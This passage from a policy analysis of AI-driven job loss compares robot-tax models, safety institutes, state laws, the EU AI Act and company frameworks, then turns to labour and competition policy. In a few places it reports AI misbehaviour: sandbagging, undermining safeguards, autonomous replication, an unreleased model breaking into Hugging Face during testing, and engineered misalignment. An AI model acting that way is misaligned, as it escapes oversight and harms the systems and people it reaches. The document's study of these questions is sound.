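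These duties are harder to carry out than a duty not to pollute. Klinova admits that a technology's effect on labour demand is very hard to predict, especially for basic research that could lead to many products. A developer who holds back may also lose the sale to a rival, the difficulty Zwetsloot and Dafoe identified with structural risks. Still, developers could at least give labour ministries a rough forecast, months ahead, of which jobs their next model will affect.

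### When to tax robots

A tax on robots is a mild form of steering that economists have modelled in some detail. It makes replacing workers slightly more expensive, which supports the wages of people who compete with machines.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, built a model in which automation keeps getting cheaper and people choose their skills. In the model, inequality could rise massively under the current US tax system. The best policy is to tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer move into other kinds of work, are still in the labour force, and to drop the tax once they retire. The tax makes more sense for a 55-year-old bookkeeper, who can't easily start again, than for a student, who can choose another career. But the case for dropping it assumes that other careers will exist, and the AI that worries people most might not leave many.

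Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, show how the best tax depends on what else a government can do:

| What the government can do | Best tax on robots |
| --- | --- |
| Give or charge each person a fixed sum, chosen individually | Zero |
| Tax each kind of worker at a different rate | Zero |
| Tax income only, on one schedule for everyone, and set it well | Small, if robots widen wage gaps |
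| Leave a flat 27 per cent income tax alone, caring only about the poorest | About 126 per cent |
| Leave the same income tax alone, caring about everyone's money equally | A subsidy of about 11 per cent |

The bottom two figures come from a simulated economy, and the other rows from the general theory. With individual payments or a separate tax rate for each kind of worker, a government can compensate the losers without discouraging the use of robots. Actual income taxes depend on what people earn, not on their occupation. If robots widen the pay gap between, for example, people who pack boxes and people who write software, a robot tax narrows it before income tax applies. Kaplow and Shavell's proof leaves out this change in earning ability.

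Costinot and Werning estimated the best tax on robots using Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of how industrial robots affected US wages between 1990 and 2007. Their main estimate in an April 2022 draft was 4.28 per cent. When the paper appeared online in a journal that December, Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reported a range of 1 to 3.7 per cent of a robot's value. Werning told him that people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". In a simple version of the model, the best tax falls as robots get cheaper and inequality rises, partly because each additional robot has less effect on relative wages.

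A robot tax is a poor substitute if a legislature refuses to redistribute, even though the 126 per cent figure might encourage people who expect legislatures to leave income taxes alone. In the simulation, even the best robot tax under a fixed income tax brings a tiny benefit compared with reforming the income tax as well.

Applying these percentages to AI would require new evidence. The best tax depends on how a technology changes wage gaps, and AI may do most harm to well-paid office workers. If AI narrowed the gaps, the formula behind the 4.28 per cent would produce a subsidy instead of a tax. The model also assumes that labour markets are competitive, with no involuntary unemployment, and that the firms making the robots earn no profit, so it leaves out the possibility that a few AI companies will take most of the gains.

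Steering also differs from robot taxes in its approach to invention. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *When robots proliferate should protectionism prevail* explains that, in Werning's framework, a government that can tax the use of a technology well has no reason to discourage people from inventing it. Klinova wants to influence what people invent because she doesn't expect governments to act in time. Both could be right, since Werning's conclusion depends on the government setting the tax well, and Klinova assumes it won't.

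A tax on AI would also be harder to collect than a tax on robots. The wage estimates rely on counts of industrial robots, defined as automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose machines. With AI, the same model subscription may help a salesperson write emails at first and do her whole job three months later, without the firm buying anything new that a tax inspector could count.

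## What safety bodies, laws and company frameworks cover

Governments and AI companies had to decide what counts as a risk from AI while researchers and economists were still arguing about it. To compare their decisions, suppose a model works exactly as its developer intended, and over a year its customers use it to replace 200,000 office workers who each earn $60,000. Together, those workers would lose $12 billion a year in wages.

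Most official definitions of AI risk leave out job loss. The reasons differ, but few amount to a judgment that it isn't a safety problem.

### Two institutes with new names

When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave it a scope ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle wrote to a select committee that the new name better reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse (UK Parliament, 2025). The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle said others were dealing with.

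Ministers presented this as a change of name. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle referred to priorities the team had "always focussed on", and Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying its focus had been on security from the start. But The Independent reported that the remit at the time also covered wider societal impacts, the risk of AI becoming autonomous, and whether safety measures worked. Either the remit narrowed, or the institute had never done much of what Sunak described. Job loss could have come under "wider societal impacts", but it is hard to fit under weapons, cyberattacks or crime.

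The US AI Safety Institute changed in a similar way in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That list did not include workforce skills, which Albergotti had found in the old institute's mandate.

A year later President Trump ordered a voluntary system for vetting new models. If developers agree, the government can spend up to a month checking the most advanced systems for national security risks before their release (Newsday, 2026). In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition letter urging the White House to release the framework for these reviews. Until it does, outsiders can't check exactly what the reviewers look for, but reviewers working under a national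 security order have little reason to look at jobs.

The move from "safety" to "security" also matters if the two words mean different things. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose using "safety" for avoiding unintended harm and "security" for withstanding deliberate attacks. A self-driving car could be safe in normal traffic, for example, but insecure because someone can hack it. The 200,000 layoffs don't fit either definition well, because there was no attack and the employers intended the cuts. The workers' hardship was arguably unintended, since the firms only wanted lower costs, but Lin and colleagues mainly mean harm from systems that malfunction, are biased or pursue the wrong goals.

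### Laws that depend on an incident

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". A harm has to meet three conditions to count:

- It kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
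- It arises from a single incident.
- In that incident the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The workers' $12 billion in lost wages is twelve times the financial threshold, but the case meets none of the three conditions. Future wages aren't property in the ordinary sense, decisions by thousands of employers over a year aren't a single incident, and selling software that does office work isn't on the list of dangerous conduct.

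The single-incident condition is useful in practice because developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and a year of layoffs has no obvious day from which to start counting. But removing the condition would not make the law cover layoffs, because even layoffs that all happened at once would not involve any of the model behavior the law lists.

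If the model, acting without supervision, stole $12 billion from the same workers' bank accounts in one attack, the theft would count as a catastrophe under SB 53, even though the workers would lose no more money than they do in a year without wages. California's legislators therefore treated economic loss as a safety matter, but only when it came about in certain ways. Courts similarly distinguish a business that harms a rival by selling a better product from one that destroys the rival's equipment.

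New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, defined the harm slightly differently, as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". That wording comes a little closer to covering lost wages, but the harm still had to come from a weapon, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Legislators amended the Act in 2026 to follow California's text closely, so it doesn't cover the layoffs either.

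These laws resemble company policies because legislators drew on those policies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Legislators who started from the companies' definitions of severe risk were likely to omit job loss if the companies had left it out.

### Europe's wide definition and short list

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk is much wider. It covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Regulators presume that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must assess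 and reduce the systemic risks it poses in the EU.

The 200,000 layoffs could plausibly count as foreseeable harm to society, and a model sold to thousands of firms can spread that harm. But the layoffs may not meet two other parts of the definition. The risk must be specific to the most capable models, which it may not be if an older, cheaper model could have done the same work. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, and even if all the jobs were in the EU, they would be only about 0.1% of jobs there.

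Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which experts drew up for the European Commission in 2025. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to economic security and from concentration of power. Layoffs could therefore be included as an additional risk, but the developer would have to add them, and a company that sells its model as a way to save on staff has an obvious reason not to.

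The EU AI Act deals with employment more directly in its rules on high-risk systems, which cover software that employers use to hire, monitor or dismiss people. Those rules would apply if the model had chosen which 200,000 people to dismiss, but they don't because it only made their work unnecessary.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is useful because it explains why a risk is in or out. The framework concerns "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economy takes damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI measures an ability closely and prepares safeguards against it, making it a Tracked Category, only if the resulting risk passes five tests. The 200,000 layoffs do badly on them:

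1. *Plausible.* OpenAI must be able to identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm. One exists here, because firms buy the model and dismiss their staff, though many more firms would have to do so for the harm to be severe.
2. *Measurable.* Tests of the model must closely track the potential for harm. OpenAI can test how well a model does office work, but not how many people its buyers will lay off.
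3. *Severe.* The $12 billion is far below hundreds of billions. It would take more than 3 million such jobs to lose $200 billion in a year. It is also debatable whether lost wages are economic damage at all, since employers or customers save much of what the workers lose.
4. *Net new.* Nobody could have produced the outcome with the tools of 2021, at least at that scale or cost. Firms could always dismiss people, but they couldn't have replaced 200,000 office workers so cheaply, so the case might pass.
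5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome happens, or no feasible remedy exists. Read literally, this might include a lost job, because the pay stops at once. But OpenAI probably meant harms that leave no time to respond, and a government has time to help people who lose their jobs over the course of a year.

The case clearly fails the third test and probably fails the second and fifth. Someone who holds the disempowerment view could reply that much larger job losses would pass the fifth test, because the people who needed a remedy could no longer make a government provide one.

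OpenAI also has Research Categories, for abilities that fail some of the tests but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. The five current categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly when tested), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Mass job loss would naturally belong in this group, and OpenAI could add it under the rules if it thought the potential harm severe enough.

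OpenAI already tracks the automation of one occupation, that of its own researchers. A model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable research engineer as an assistant, relative to a 2024 baseline. The Critical level includes fully automated AI research. OpenAI is concerned that AI research could speed up until people could no longer oversee it. The thresholds don't take into account the effect on researchers' employment.

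OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is the closest precedent for job loss. The company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of its challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". The second reason applies at least as well to mass unemployment. But OpenAI also said that its wider safety work deals with many harms too small for the framework, so the company may still treat an excluded harm as a safety matter.

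OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice, covers persuasion again. It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation as well as for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks in the EU Code. So regulators can make a company assess a type of risk that didn't meet the company's own criteria, and they could do the same with labour displacement.

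OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), this came after the company found that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had said in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document again before any of its models became Critical. But in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, it gave Astra that rating under the existing framework.

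OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement by mid-November. Its 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers sandboxes, alignment tests, monitoring and incident disclosure. Both events that prompted the rewrite concerned cybersecurity, so there is little reason to expect a new version to add job loss.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework "to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems". In the first version, from 2023, catastrophic risks meant devastation that a model directly caused, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which are close to OpenAI's figures. The word "directly" would probably have excluded layoffs on any scale, because employers decide whom to dismiss.

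According to GovAI, that version also committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The company rewrote much of the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has sections on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports.

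Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger of misaligned models in high-stakes settings and gives updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. None of these would cover the 200,000 layoffs. Like OpenAI, Anthropic monitors the automation of research because of its effect on the pace of AI progress. According to its log of policy changes, Anthropic clarified the research threshold in April 2026, including what it meant by AI doubling the rate of progress.

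Leaving mass unemployment out of this policy is consistent with Amodei's essay, which separates economic risks from security ones. But the policy is not a complete list of the risks the company's leaders consider grave.

### An accord on models that behave as intended

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page document commits each company to four layers of checks: internal controls on its models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee.

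The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) contains the longest extracts from the accord. The signatories agree to have controls that ensure their technology "behaves as intended" and to make sure that their models do not hack into technical systems. They will also monitor the models in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, the same three areas that the Commerce Department had named for CAISI.

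The model in the invented case behaved as intended and reliably did the work of 200,000 people, so the controls would not detect a problem.

Wang and Wu (2026), two researchers at Boston University, made this criticism soon afterwards in a Chinese business newspaper, in *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均* ("How to avoid unequal gains and risks in the AI era"). They point out that the accord does not deal with employment or income distribution, and they want AI governance to include both technical safety and worker protection.

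The US government may still take up the subject. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring say that it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by early February 2027. That report could easily cover jobs, although the list of groups to consult doesn't include trade unions.

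### Reports that include work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers job loss. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning risks from the wide adoption of AI. EU law uses "systemic" in a different sense. The report's systemic risks include effects on labour markets, which a model can cause even when it works perfectly. The experts found no clear effect on total employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

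The invented case is clearly within the report's scope, but nobody is required to act on the report. The experts summarise evidence for governments without making policy recommendations, and companies have no duty to respond.

The report's scope has also changed from year to year. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 edition used "safety" broadly enough to include preventing people from using AI "for nefarious purposes". That edition also had sections on market concentration and on the gap between countries in AI research. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the newest capabilities. It kept the section on labour markets but has no separate section on market concentration or the research gap.

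China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025, also covers work. It separates risks in the technology itself, risks in its applications, and knock-on effects on society. The last group includes disruption to the structure of employment and a wider gap between people who can benefit from AI and those who can't. Unlike SB 53, the framework is guidance and sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so the committee could include slow, diffuse harms without defining when a company has broken a rule.

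| | What counts as a risk | Threshold | Job loss | Inequality or concentration of power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Serious risks with security implications | No figure | Not a stated priority | Not a stated priority |
| US CAISI | "Demonstrable" national security risks | No figure | Outside | Outside |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | Presumed above 10^25 training operations | Arguably inside | Arguably inside |
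| EU Code of Practice | Four fixed risks, plus others that developers identify | Developers set risk tiers | Inside only if a developer adds it | Concentration of power is an example of a risk to consider |
| California's SB 53 | Help with weapons, unsupervised attacks and crimes, evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Outside | Outside |
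| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Outside | Outside |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, malfunctions, effects of wide adoption | None | Monitored | No separate section |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Technical risks, risks in use, effects on society | No deaths or damage figure | Inside, as guidance | Unequal access to AI is inside |
| White House Accord | Models that don't behave as intended | None | Outside | Outside |
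| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Risks that pass five tests | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Outside at present | Outside at present |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophic risks | Capability thresholds | No threshold for it | Perhaps inside where someone tampers with a model |

### Which exclusions are matters of principle

If the model in the invented case instead removed 5 million jobs in a month, and benefit offices couldn't cope, the workers would lose $300 billion a year at $60,000 a job. The case could then pass OpenAI's severity test and would have a much better chance of passing the fifth test. OpenAI's exclusion of the smaller case therefore depends mainly on size, speed and measurement. The White House Accord excludes job loss because of the kind of harm it is, so even 50 million lost jobs would fall outside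 it as long as the model behaved as intended.

SB 53 is somewhere between the two. It requires a single incident, but it also requires an attack, a crime, help with a weapon or a loss of control, so lawful dismissals would not qualify, however many there were. A legislator could vote for this definition to get a clear trigger for incident reports and still think mass unemployment was an urgent AI safety problem. People who hold the narrow view can cite SB 53 as evidence that catastrophes are easier to write into a law of this type, but it is poor evidence about what researchers should study.

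The reasons given for excluding a harm usually rely on a division of labour. Kyle said that others were dealing with bias and free speech, and OpenAI said that persuasion needs solutions across society. Neither claimed that these harms were unimportant. The same reasons would support excluding job loss only if someone else is responsible for it.

Concentration of power is covered slightly better than inequality, at least where someone tampers with a model. Anthropic's August risk report assesses "deliberately engineered misalignment" and rates the risk as low. This seems to cover the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear. But a leader who openly replaced reluctant officials with obedient AI wouldn't need to tamper with a model. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from catastrophic risk, so it would cover such a leader in Washington only if the replacement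 were illegal and led to one of the harms the law lists.

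## Who handles job loss, inequality and concentrated power

A safety institute can reasonably leave job loss to other institutions if they are dealing with it. Labour ministries, courts, legislatures and competition regulators have begun to respond to AI, but so far they have done more to measure job loss and train workers than to slow automation or share out its gains. Political control is harder to leave to others, because the institutions that should stop someone from seizing power rely on officials and soldiers whom AI might replace.

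### How one order divided the work

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. It covered weapons, cyberattacks, competition and jobs in a single policy, but Biden gave each task to people who already dealt with the subject:

- The Commerce Department had to write guidelines for testing models and collect safety-test results from the developers of the largest ones.
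- The Energy Department had to build tests for nuclear, biological and similar threats.
- The Labor Secretary had to report on how well federal agencies could support workers displaced by AI, and to write principles for employers.
- The chair of the Council of Economic Advisers had to report on AI's effects on the labour market.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent regulator, received only encouragement to use its existing powers to protect competition in AI.

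HackerNoon's *Biden Signs Executive Order to Support Workers Affected by AI* reproduces the order's section on workers, which set a 180-day deadline for both labour reports.

Biden therefore treated job loss as part of AI policy but left it to general institutions. Commerce staff who tested models did not have to learn about unemployment insurance. This division of work is a good answer to Albergotti's worry about one agency trying to handle every effect of AI.

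The instructions on labour were weaker than those on dangerous models, though. The Commerce Department could require developers to report, using a law that gives the president powers over industry. The Labor Department had to write a report and draw up principles that employers did not have to follow. A president can't create a large new benefit by executive order, because Congress controls federal spending.

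President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *Worker Policy Watch*, from the workers' rights advocacy group NELP, described the revocation as an attempt to halt progress on guardrails for AI. The revocation did not undo work that officials had already finished. The Council of Economic Advisers had published its report, the Labor Department had issued its principles, and the safety institute at Commerce kept operating until it was renamed. But developers no longer had to report their safety tests, because that requirement depended on the order and Commerce had never completed the regulation that would have replaced it.

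The division of responsibility between departments also remained. In February 2026 Keith Sonderling, then the deputy labor secretary, said that any job displacement is "back on the Department of Labor", according to MeriTalk's *DOL’s Sonderling Touts AI Literacy as Key to Workforce Readiness*.

Under Trump, the department expected workers rather than employers to adapt. Biden had asked for guidance on how employers should behave. Trump's department published a framework for teaching people to use AI, and ExecutiveGov's *DOL Introduces AI Literacy Framework* says it also encouraged using existing federal training money for AI skills. Such lessons could help someone whose job is changing, but they would have done little for the imagined firm's thousand workers, whose jobs the model took over completely.

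### Counting the jobs

Measuring displacement is mainly a task for statistics agencies, which can run surveys and collect records from employers. In the United States, under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Labor Department was to lead this work with the Bureau of Labor Statistics and two statistical agencies at the Commerce Department. The main product was to be an "AI workforce hub", a website combining government figures with data from companies.

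In April 2026 an official promised the hub in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*. It still had not opened in July, when Sonderling, by then acting secretary, told senators that the department could use it to sign agreements to get information from AI developers. FedScoop's *Labor Department eyes AI curriculum akin to China's teachings* reports that he expected the BLS to eventually take over the question of job losses.

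In August the Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). It also plans to add questions about AI to its survey of how Americans spend their time, for two years from January 2027. Researchers will be able to see when people use AI and for which tasks, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch*. Neither project will count layoffs. Employers can keep hiring for an occupation that is highly exposed to AI, and people who lose their jobs to AI may never use it themselves.

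Two bills in Congress would collect evidence from employers. The Workforce Transparency Act would let companies voluntarily give the Labor Department anonymised data and stop agencies from drawing an "adverse inference" about those that refused. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support it, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would instead require companies to disclose layoffs related to AI.

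Voluntary data could badly understate how many employers have cut jobs because of AI. Suppose 20 of 100 large employers have done so. If half of the other 80 share their data but only two of the 20 do, the database will show cuts at two employers out of 42, or about 5 per cent, when the true figure is 20 per cent. Compulsory disclosure would remove that bias, but employers would still decide whether to call a layoff AI-related. Some would rather blame AI than admit that they hired too many people.

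Britain set up an AI and Future of Work Unit in January 2026 to monitor AI's effects on jobs and advise ministers on when to act. The unit specialises in AI, but ministries would still run benefits and training. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposes a similar small government unit for the United States, which would track AI across the economy by sector, test whether existing institutions could cope, and flag early signs that they should respond. This seems a sensible use of a specialist institution, because knowing what models can do helps much more with forecasting layoffs than with paying benefits.

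International bodies also study AI's effects on work and advise governments. In 2024 economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that about 40 per cent of jobs were exposed to AI. In 2025 researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated that one in four workers worldwide was in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI. The two estimates define exposure differently, and neither is a forecast of unemployment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, surveys workers and employers and publishes principles for AI. None of these three organisations can require a government to compensate displaced workers.

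### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

Governments could respond to job loss at several points, before or after an employer decides to automate. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from the Washington think tank, sorts the possible measures into four groups:

| Group | Purpose | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brakes | Slow the automation of jobs without discouraging all use of AI | Illinois laws of 2025 against using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals |
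| Steers | Influence what employers and workers choose | New York bills to tax companies that replace workers, or withhold subsidies from them |
| Buffers | Reduce the harm to people who lose work | New Jersey bills for a right to retraining |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work, or who shares in the wealth | A shorter working week, or a public wealth fund |

Brookings argues that governments will need all four because each serves a different purpose. Retraining, for instance, doesn't create vacancies. This resembles Tinbergen's point that independent goals need separate instruments. The argument doesn't settle which one a legislature with little money should fund first, but Brookings does give priority to buying time.

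State legislatures have done the most to slow the replacement of workers by AI. Many of their laws started as protection for patients, students and consumers. A rule that a therapist must be human protects patients from bad advice and therapists from replacement, so one law can serve as both a safety measure and a jobs measure. Brookings hopes that rules requiring human judgment in sensitive decisions might grow into wider support for workers, but it notes that relatively few people have ever made decisions about matters such as parole or public benefits. A rule may also require only that a person approve the model's answer, which would save just one job in 50 if one reviewer could check all the work that 50 caseworkers used to do.

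California's September 2026 law against AI-only firing decisions would help a driver fired by a scheduling system because of a faulty record. Neither it nor the EU's rules on software for dismissing staff would stop the imagined firm's layoffs.

Chinese labour law has given some workers more protection. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, a company had dismissed a map-data worker after automating his work. Chinese employers can end a contract after a major change in the circumstances it was based on. The arbitrators held that adopting AI was the company's own business choice and did not count as such a change, so the dismissal was unlawful. A court in Hangzhou reached a similar result in 2026 in the case of a man who refused a transfer to a lower-paid job.

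On that reasoning, the imagined firm would have needed another legal ground for its layoffs, or would have had to offer its workers reasonable alternatives. Arbitrators and judges applied ordinary employment law, so no AI regulator was needed. But the rulings protect only people who already have contracts, and they may make firms more cautious about hiring. China also has a national policy of spreading AI quickly through the economy, so the rulings don't mean it has decided to stop automation.

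Steers leave more to employers. Brookings' *Building pro-worker AI* defines pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable". The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want governments to encourage these technologies through taxes, public investment and procurement. For example, a health ministry could buy software that helps nurses diagnose more conditions and reject software whose only benefit is a smaller staff. Officials would have to predict a product's effects, which Klinova found very hard, but they would at least be judging a particular product in a particular hospital.

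Workers could have some say over AI through collective bargaining. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI in their contract after a strike in 2023. Most American workers lack this option, because just under 6 per cent of those in the private sector belong to a union. Brookings researchers found in 2024 that the jobs most exposed to AI were the least unionised.

### Help after a layoff

In the United States, workers who lose their jobs usually turn first to Unemployment Insurance, which federal and state governments run together. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* supports this kind of general help because it reaches whoever loses a job, without Congress having to predict who that will be. If Congress had created wage subsidies for radiologists because it expected AI to replace them, and they then kept their jobs, the money would have gone to the wrong people.

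This is probably the best practical argument for the general-institutions view, but it assumes that displaced workers lose a job. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* describes Unemployment Insurance as temporary, partial income support for people who lost work through no fault of their own. It doesn't cover a graduate who can't find a first job, or the lower pay of someone who finds another job at two-thirds of her old wage. If AI harms workers mainly through weaker hiring and lower wages, a benefit that pays out whatever the cause of job loss can still miss most of the harm.

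Several proposals would fill these gaps. Wage insurance pays workers who have to take a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages. If it covered half, a designer whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would receive $10,000 a year for a limited time. Anthropic favours a capped version, and acknowledges that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging than those in the United States. It also suggests that in a severe downturn governments should make monthly payments to new entrants to the workforce who have looked for work and not found it. *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026) also proposes federal wage insurance, along with a national unemployment benefit.

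In November 2026 the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research group that studies inequality and growth, published *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence*. The group argues that uncertainty about the speed and scale of displacement is "no excuse" for failing to pass policies that can help workers now. In earlier work, it similarly argued for strengthening social insurance before a disruption, and for adding income support and help with finding work if a large one comes. The case for acting early is strong for reforms that would be useful in any recession, but less convincing for a programme that would be worth having only if AI replaced workers on a large scale.

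So far, governments have mostly offered training. In 2026, the US Labor Department and the National Science Foundation agreed to work together on AI skills and labour-market research. According to *DOL, NSF Partner on AI-Ready Workforce Initiative* (Smith, 2026), the agreement supports a programme with up to $224 million for as many as 56 state and territorial hubs, or about $4 million each. The hubs are also meant to speed up AI adoption, so the money may help some workers keep up with the technology and also help some employers operate with fewer workers.

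RAISE US, a private non-profit run by Gina Raimondo, has more to spend. It started with more than $500 million for education and training, according to the Associated Press' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). As Biden's commerce secretary, Raimondo was responsible for the safety part of his 2023 order, and she now works on the part he gave to the Labor Department. The group is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. It can test ideas that a federal department might take years to approve, but it has no duty to help workers in other states.

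### Sharing the gains

Legislatures, which set taxes and benefits, and tax authorities, which collect the money, are responsible for redistribution. In 2025, though not because of AI, Congress created investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the government for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5 per cent a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 by a child's eighteenth birthday. Anthropic wants to extend such accounts to adults, starting with young people and workers in exposed occupations, and to allow shares in AI companies to fund them. It accepts that this would not protect anyone who loses a job soon.

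The accounts belong to a plan with three tiers, which depend mainly on the unemployment rate:

- *About 5 per cent.* Governments set up the accounts, wage insurance, training grants and tax credits for companies that move staff into new roles.
- *About 10 per cent.* They extend unemployment benefits automatically, pay people who have run out of them, and manage the pace at which firms displace workers.
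- *Above historical peaks.* They replace incomes for much of the workforce and look for new revenue, perhaps from capital gains, consumption or the use of AI.

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because it is familiar and regularly measured. But the rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Suppose a town has 95 people in work and five looking for it, so unemployment is 5 per cent. If ten workers lose their jobs to AI and give up looking, the rate rises only to 5.6 per cent (five out of 90), though more than a tenth of the jobs have gone. Anthropic also recommends watching participation, wages and labour's share of income, which would show this. It doesn't say what should happen if those measures got much worse while unemployment stayed low.

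In The American Prospect, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, calls for a tax on AI that would pay for new jobs as fast as AI eliminated old ones, with a rate that rose or fell as necessary. He models the tax on a charge that American telephone companies pay and regulators adjust every quarter. He says that slowing the adoption of AI would be "a feature as much as a bug".

Setting the tax rate would require knowing how many jobs are lost to AI, which nobody yet knows. Suppose 100,000 job losses in a year are attributed to AI, and a public job costs $60,000. Replacing all the lost jobs would cost $6 billion, or 3 per cent of $200 billion in AI revenue. But if a recession caused half of the losses, the correct rate would be 1.5 per cent. Casar could avoid this problem by tying the tax to total unemployment, but then AI companies would pay for recessions they didn't cause.

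In 2024, IMF economists advised against special taxes on AI because such taxes might slow productivity growth. They preferred to improve the taxation of income from capital in general. That reform would also apply to landlords whose gains have nothing to do with AI, which is a problem only if the purpose is to make AI companies pay for the harm they do.

### Market power and political power

Competition authorities deal with market power. In the United States these are the FTC and the Justice Department, in the European Union mainly the European Commission, and in Britain the Competition and Markets Authority. They can investigate companies and challenge mergers, and they or the courts can order a company to change its conduct. The Justice Department won a case over Google's search monopoly under an antitrust law from 1890. In September 2025, the judge in that case barred Google from making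 exclusive distribution deals for its search engine and for its Gemini AI app, which was then less than three years old.

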